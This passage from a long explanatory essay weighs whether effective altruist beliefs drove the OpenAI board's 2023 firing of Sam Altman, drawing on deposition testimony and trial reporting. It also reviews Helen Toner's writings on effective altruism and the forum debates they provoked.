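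Toner contradicted Sutskever when the transcript came out. "This part is false," she wrote in a social media post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. She said she had not made the call with Anthropic happen, and she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors had supported a merger. The same article says Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, which goes beyond his testimony. Field and Lopatto reported that jurors at the trial heard her say that making Dario Amodei chief executive was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

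Her two statements are compatible, since one can consider an option without supporting it. Both witnesses had a personal stake. Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, while Toner had her reputation to protect. His testimony against Altman went against his financial interest, so it is more persuasive than his recollection of who favoured the merger.

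The talks would be stronger evidence of motive if the directors had planned them, but nothing public suggests that they had. They first appointed Murati, who had no evident connection to Anthropic's leadership, and WilmerHale found that they had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. With employees in revolt, they needed someone who could run a frontier AI laboratory, and very few people could. Still, they turned to Anthropic, a rival that Toner had praised in print a month earlier, which gives some indication of whom she trusted with the technology.

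In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyers tried to connect these facts. One of them asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Holden Karnofsky was associated with it, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever replied that he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy. The lawyer then asked about the paper, and later about the merger. Her questions followed the version of the EA explanation that is based on personal and professional ties, though she did not mention effective altruism in them.

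Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in substance, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the mission and not to the company's survival, though her answer sounds like zealotry to critics. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think November 2023 was one of them.

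### Whether the seat belonged to EA

One argument on LessWrong, an online forum that many effective altruists read, is that EA in effect held the board seat that Open Philanthropy gained through its grant and that later passed to Toner. On this view, the people who filled the seat owed part of their influence to a movement that claims unusually high ethical standards, so their conduct reflects on the movement whatever their reasons were.

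Others on the forum replied that Karnofsky's effective altruism was not the main reason OpenAI accepted him. Open Philanthropy's money and the personal standing of Karnofsky and Moskovitz could have been enough. The original argument also fits Toner better than McCauley. McCauley joined the board in November 2018, while Karnofsky still held his seat, so she cannot have inherited it from him.

As a claim about responsibility, this seems largely right about Toner, and it makes how the board acted more important than why. The directors' conduct looks bad. Field and Lopatto reported from Toner's testimony that the directors gave neither Altman nor Brockman a chance to respond, did not pull their personnel files, and consulted no investors or customers. Murati said the board had not followed a trustworthy process. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board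 matters". These accounts are reasons to question the judgement of people whom EA helped into positions of power, but they are not evidence that EA beliefs drove the decision.

### Beliefs about risk and the weight of a lie

There is not enough evidence to determine how far the directors' beliefs about AI made Altman's alleged dishonesty seem worse. Someone who expects AI to become extremely dangerous will be more willing to fire an unreliable chief executive, even if every complaint is about candour.

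Several witnesses seem to have reasoned in this way. McCauley spoke of "real doubts" about what Altman was telling the board, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior did not serve "any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI as one, The Star reported. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi", according to Field. This was her interpretation, sent privately to the man they had fired, but she had just been talking to the directors.

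Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes similar doubts among people close to Altman, who questioned whether he could be trusted with the technology as well as the company. The New Yorker drew on memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who had once advised Open Philanthropy.

Such beliefs, and the vote to remove Altman, could have come from EA convictions or from an ordinary understanding of a director's duty. A director who took OpenAI's mission seriously had to care whether the chief executive told the truth about safety. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit board could not accept a false claim that a model needed no safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe.

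D'Angelo's vote is the closest thing to a test of whether effective altruism drove the decision. He had no known EA commitment, had found the problem with the Startup Fund, and voted with Toner and McCauley. This shows that a director did not have to be an effective altruist to want Altman gone, but not whether Toner and McCauley would have reached the same conclusion without their EA beliefs.

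## What has Toner said about effective altruism and about the label?

On 16 October 2014, nine years before the vote at OpenAI, Toner set out her idea of effective altruism in an essay, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*. She posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main online forum. She signed it only "Helen", but a reply from 2019 gives her full name, and in the comments she mentions organising EA Melbourne.

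### The 2014 essay

Toner argued that effective altruism is a question about how a person can do the most good with whatever resources they have. She therefore thought it made no sense to ask, as newcomers do, how effective altruism is defined, what it claims, or what a person has to believe or do to be an effective altruist. In her view, those questions do make sense for feminism, secularism and libertarianism, because each of those movements is an answer to a question. Feminists hold that men and women should be equal, secularists that the church should have no role in government, and libertarians that government should have only a small role in private life.

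People who ask this often reach similar conclusions, such as earning to give or favouring work in poorer countries. Toner thought these conclusions were sensible but not part of the movement's core.

Toner therefore objected to the label "effective altruist". The word "feminist" names a supporter of feminism, but "effective altruist" combines a common adjective with a common noun, so it sounds like a boast. People who use it to say that effective altruism is important are heard as claiming to perform "selfless acts in a manner that is successful, efficient, fruitful or efficacious". Toner already found the movement's name "slightly impudent" because it implies that other altruism doesn't work, and she thought calling oneself an effective altruist was much worse. The label also led to questions with no useful answer, such as how much one must donate to qualify.

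Toner suggested "aspiring effective altruist", "interested in Effective Altruism" and "member of the Effective Altruism movement" as alternatives to "effective altruist", and asked readers when the shorter term might still be appropriate. She objected to the label rather than the movement. If she did later call herself an effective altruist, as the Guardian reported, she ignored her own advice without contradicting her view of EA.

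Toner applied the same reasoning to causes. Animal rights, extreme poverty and the welfare of future generations were prominent in EA because they seemed to offer large opportunities to do good, and she wrote that priorities had to change as soon as that judgement changed. She took GiveWell as her model, because it revised its recommendations as it got new evidence and never treated deworming or cash transfers as its purpose. She joined GiveWell's staff within about a year.

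If the favoured causes are only best guesses, people who care about other causes may have better guesses. Toner told supporters not to brush these people off, and listed things effective altruists did not know how to do: think about political change, measure the long-term effects of educating poor children, or compare research into cures with immediate treatment. She said supporters should tell anyone who disagreed that they really wanted to be persuaded.

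She ended by saying she could imagine a future in which she disagreed with "the set of people that identify with the 'EA movement'", but not one in which she had stopped trying to work out how to do the most good. By this standard, commitment to the aim and loyalty to the community are separate, and neither is evidence of the other. She also thought the question of who "counts" was moot, because anyone honestly trying to do the most good would qualify. That test is too loose to settle the later argument about OpenAI's board, since every director, including Altman, could have claimed to pass it.

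### The argument over the name

A commenter called Kerry replied that people like to build identities and act on them, so a movement that wants to grow should offer one. Toner accepted that a shared identity brought "huge benefits", including community and commitment, but did not accept that "effective altruist" was the right name for it.

Her reason came from running EA Melbourne. She cared most about the first impressions of people who might have a large impact on the world, and she expected them to be more analytical and sceptical than most. In her experience, such people disliked it when a group that met every few weeks to talk called itself effective and altruistic. They also disliked hearing that the best way to improve the world was to maximise their earnings and donate to global health charities. This is one organiser's impression, unsupported by data, but it shows that she objected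 to the label partly because she thought it put off potentially influential people she wanted to recruit.

Another commenter, pappubahry, had donated a quarter of their salary for five years and wanted to keep the noun "effective altruist", because "aspiring" undersold what such a donor had already done. Toner conceded that "aspiring" didn't quite fit in that case, though she still saw a difference between trying to be effective and being effective. She said she wasn't sure whether the clearer name might be worth some "slightly poor epistemology".

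Readers proposed "do-bester", "good-seeker", "pragmatic altruist" and "skeptical altruist", but none caught on. One reader recalled that "effective altruists" had replaced "super-duper hardcore people", and that nobody had meant the new term for the public. Another warned that without a short, memorable alternative, people would end up using "effective altruists" anyway, and they did. Toner had feared that people would sound boastful when they applied the label to themselves, but it caused a different problem in November 2023, when commentators used it to explain what she had done.

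### Does EA answer a question after all?

Kerry's other objection, to the essay's central claim, was that effective altruism does answer the question "what should I do with my life", and that its answer is to do the most good with the resources available. Toner replied that if this were the core idea, her whole post would be wrong, but that none of the introductions to EA she had linked to said what anyone "should" do. She said organisations encouraged people to donate because money could now improve lives unusually easily, and because anyone with values has a reason to spread them. She found it "very off-putting" to think of persuading others to do good as the central philosophy of her life, and said she loved EA for being "driven by curiosity and compassion, not moralising".

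Kerry suspected that the introductions left out "should" for public relations reasons, and added that EA sometimes leads people to change their lives, which questions do not usually do. Pappubahry argued that feminism can also be framed as a question. If its starting premise is equality between men and women, feminism asks how society is unequal and how to remake it.

This last point is hard to answer, because almost any movement can take the form of a question once its members agree on a premise, and effective altruists have premises too. Robert Wiblin, another commenter, listed some of them: that everyone matters roughly equally, that non-humans deserve some weight, and that one should compare all the options with an open mind and use evidence and reason. Toner called this a great comment and said she would include these points if she rewrote the essay. She also said she had meant only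 to change "the feeling or connotations" around effective altruism, not to give a formal definition.

With that concession, the essay works better as advice than as description. Someone who must accept Wiblin's list has something to believe, so Toner's opening questions do have answers. Her advice to treat conclusions as tentative still stands, though a movement may fail to follow it.

James Fodor's *Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question* (2019) argued that Toner had failed to show that effective altruism is a question rather than an ideology. He made the case again in 2023 in *Is EA an Ideology?*, an episode of the podcast Critiques of EA. He defined an ideology as a set of beliefs and perspectives that shapes how its followers see the world. In his account, they favour some questions, answer them with particular methods, and so come to favour some answers and neglect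 the rest.

Toner's question was Fodor's first example. A Marxist might ask which oppressive systems cause the most suffering and how to dismantle them, and someone concerned with duty might ask what we owe to people in absolute poverty. Asking how to do the *most* good already assumes that one can compare the value of different causes, and that historical ties between the helper and the helped are not critical. Fodor also observed that effective altruists relied almost entirely on experiments, mathematical models and abstract philosophy, and mostly ignored sociology, ethnography and history. He took no position on whether they were right, but he thought the choice came from ideology, because they had spent little time discussing it.

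His main example of a favoured answer was AI safety. He summarised the usual argument for it, which resembles Karnofsky's from 2016: the danger is plausible and enormous, and few people are working on it. He then made similar arguments for overthrowing global capitalism, investigating which religion is true, and responding to resource depletion. He complained that effective altruists had barely considered these causes, though he was not recommending them, and reported that a search of the forum for "resource depletion" found nothing.

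The parallel is weaker than it looks because Fodor's version of the AI argument includes the claim that useful action is possible now, which his three alternatives leave out. Someone could accept that capitalism causes great suffering and still doubt that another researcher would help to replace it. The forum search is also crude evidence, and Fodor himself cited a short article by Wiblin on why effective altruists do not work on resource scarcity. But his point about the question itself holds, because the question already contains the assumptions before anyone compares causes.

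Some of Fodor's readers agreed that EA was an ideology but still wanted to keep Toner's ideal of treating it as a question. One granted that EA was an ideology by most definitions, but thought that returning to the question protected members from groupthink. Another reported "quite some social disapproval" for arguing that AI safety was not an effective cause. A third replied that an ideological community would have voted the post down, and it had a score of 28. *Learning from non-EAs who seek to do good*, written in December 2022 after a year of close contact with the movement, noted that members often cited Toner's title but found that EA mostly worked as an ideology.

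### "Quasi-disillusioned"

Toner had already made a similar point in *Leaning into EA Disillusionment*, posted on 21 July 2022. She wrote that EA presents itself as having few intellectual prerequisites, but that its ideas are "built on a very specific set of paradigms and assumptions". Her examples from her own field included the assumptions that AI work divides into technical safety and governance, and that alignment is the most important kind of safety research. She also wrote that EA thinking on AI policy was "much shakier than people treat it as".

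The post describes how committed people leave EA. They become infatuated with it and may change careers and friends for it. Then they begin to have doubts, often after finding that the people they deferred to were less reliable than they had assumed. Finally they distance themselves, and many leave without explaining why. Toner thought this deprived the movement of its best critics, because those who knew its faults had no energy left to describe them. She advised newcomers to keep friends outside EA, to take their doubts seriously, and not to build a career on someone else's reasoning.

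Toner had been through all three stages but had not left. She wrote, "I would maybe describe myself as 'quasi-disillusioned.'" She often agreed with disillusioned friends on the substance but was more inclined to keep engaging with EA, "though with more distance than in the past". She thought this might be because she had gone through the stages relatively quickly and early. In the comments, where she still posts as Helen, she described readers "more similar to me" as people who engaged somewhat with EA and felt some distance they found hard to explain.

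This description is more credible because Toner wrote it four months before FTX collapsed and sixteen months before the vote on Altman, when she had little public reason to play down her ties. She also still wrote as a member, using "we" for the movement and "EAs" for its people, the kind of label she had argued against in 2014. At some point between the two posts, she had also helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaking fund. She told forum users that she had more direct control over it than over any other funding source she could influence.

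The post contains harsher lines, including one that calls EA "more of a social club" than a serious intellectual community. These appear in quotation marks as the thoughts of a typical disillusioned person, so it would be wrong to quote them as Toner's own. When a reader asked where they came from, she said they were a mixture of things she had felt, heard from others, or more or less made up.

Her proposed solution was still close to the one in the 2014 essay. In another comment, she complained that EA in effect introduced itself as having worked out how to do the most good and offering four options. She would instead begin with the idea that some ways of helping achieve far more than others, then discuss the income gap between countries, and only then bring up the less intuitive conclusions.

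### Since November 2023

That description from July 2022 is Toner's last known statement about her own place in effective altruism. Since the firing, she has talked at length about OpenAI and AI policy, and readers can easily mistake those remarks for statements about the movement.

Bobrowsky (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a December interview for The Wall Street Journal, that Toner had become a "symbol of tension" between advocates of AI safety and people who put technological progress first. Toner told her that the directors had wanted to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". This statement is about the board's motive and doesn't show whether Toner was an effective altruist at the time.

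In September 2025 Toner recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, the EA careers organisation. The host was Wiblin, who had commented on her essay eleven years earlier. He asked how the criticism of the board had affected her career, and she said she saw "really wide-ranging reactions about what we did". She also explained why she rejects "non-proliferation" as a model for AI, meaning limiting who can have it, as governments have done with nuclear weapons. Her position on non-proliferation isn't evidence of whether she still identifies with effective altruism. Many people who worry about AI risk might disagree with her, but by her own 2014 argument, disagreeing about a policy does not put anyone outside effective altruism.

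Toner's biography on her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, is also inconclusive. In it, she lists Open Philanthropy among her past employers and says that she writes about the transition to a world with "extremely advanced AI systems". This is close to the concern that led Open Philanthropy to AI in 2016, but many people with no connection to EA now share it.

Others have continued to use her framing of the movement. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defended EA that October, after the Department of War's technology office attacked it by name. She argued that the public was judging the movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, even in AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. This is a fair answer to people who call EA a religion. It is less likely to persuade officials who object to any call for slower AI development, because they disagree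 with one of the movement's conclusions, no matter how loosely its members hold it.
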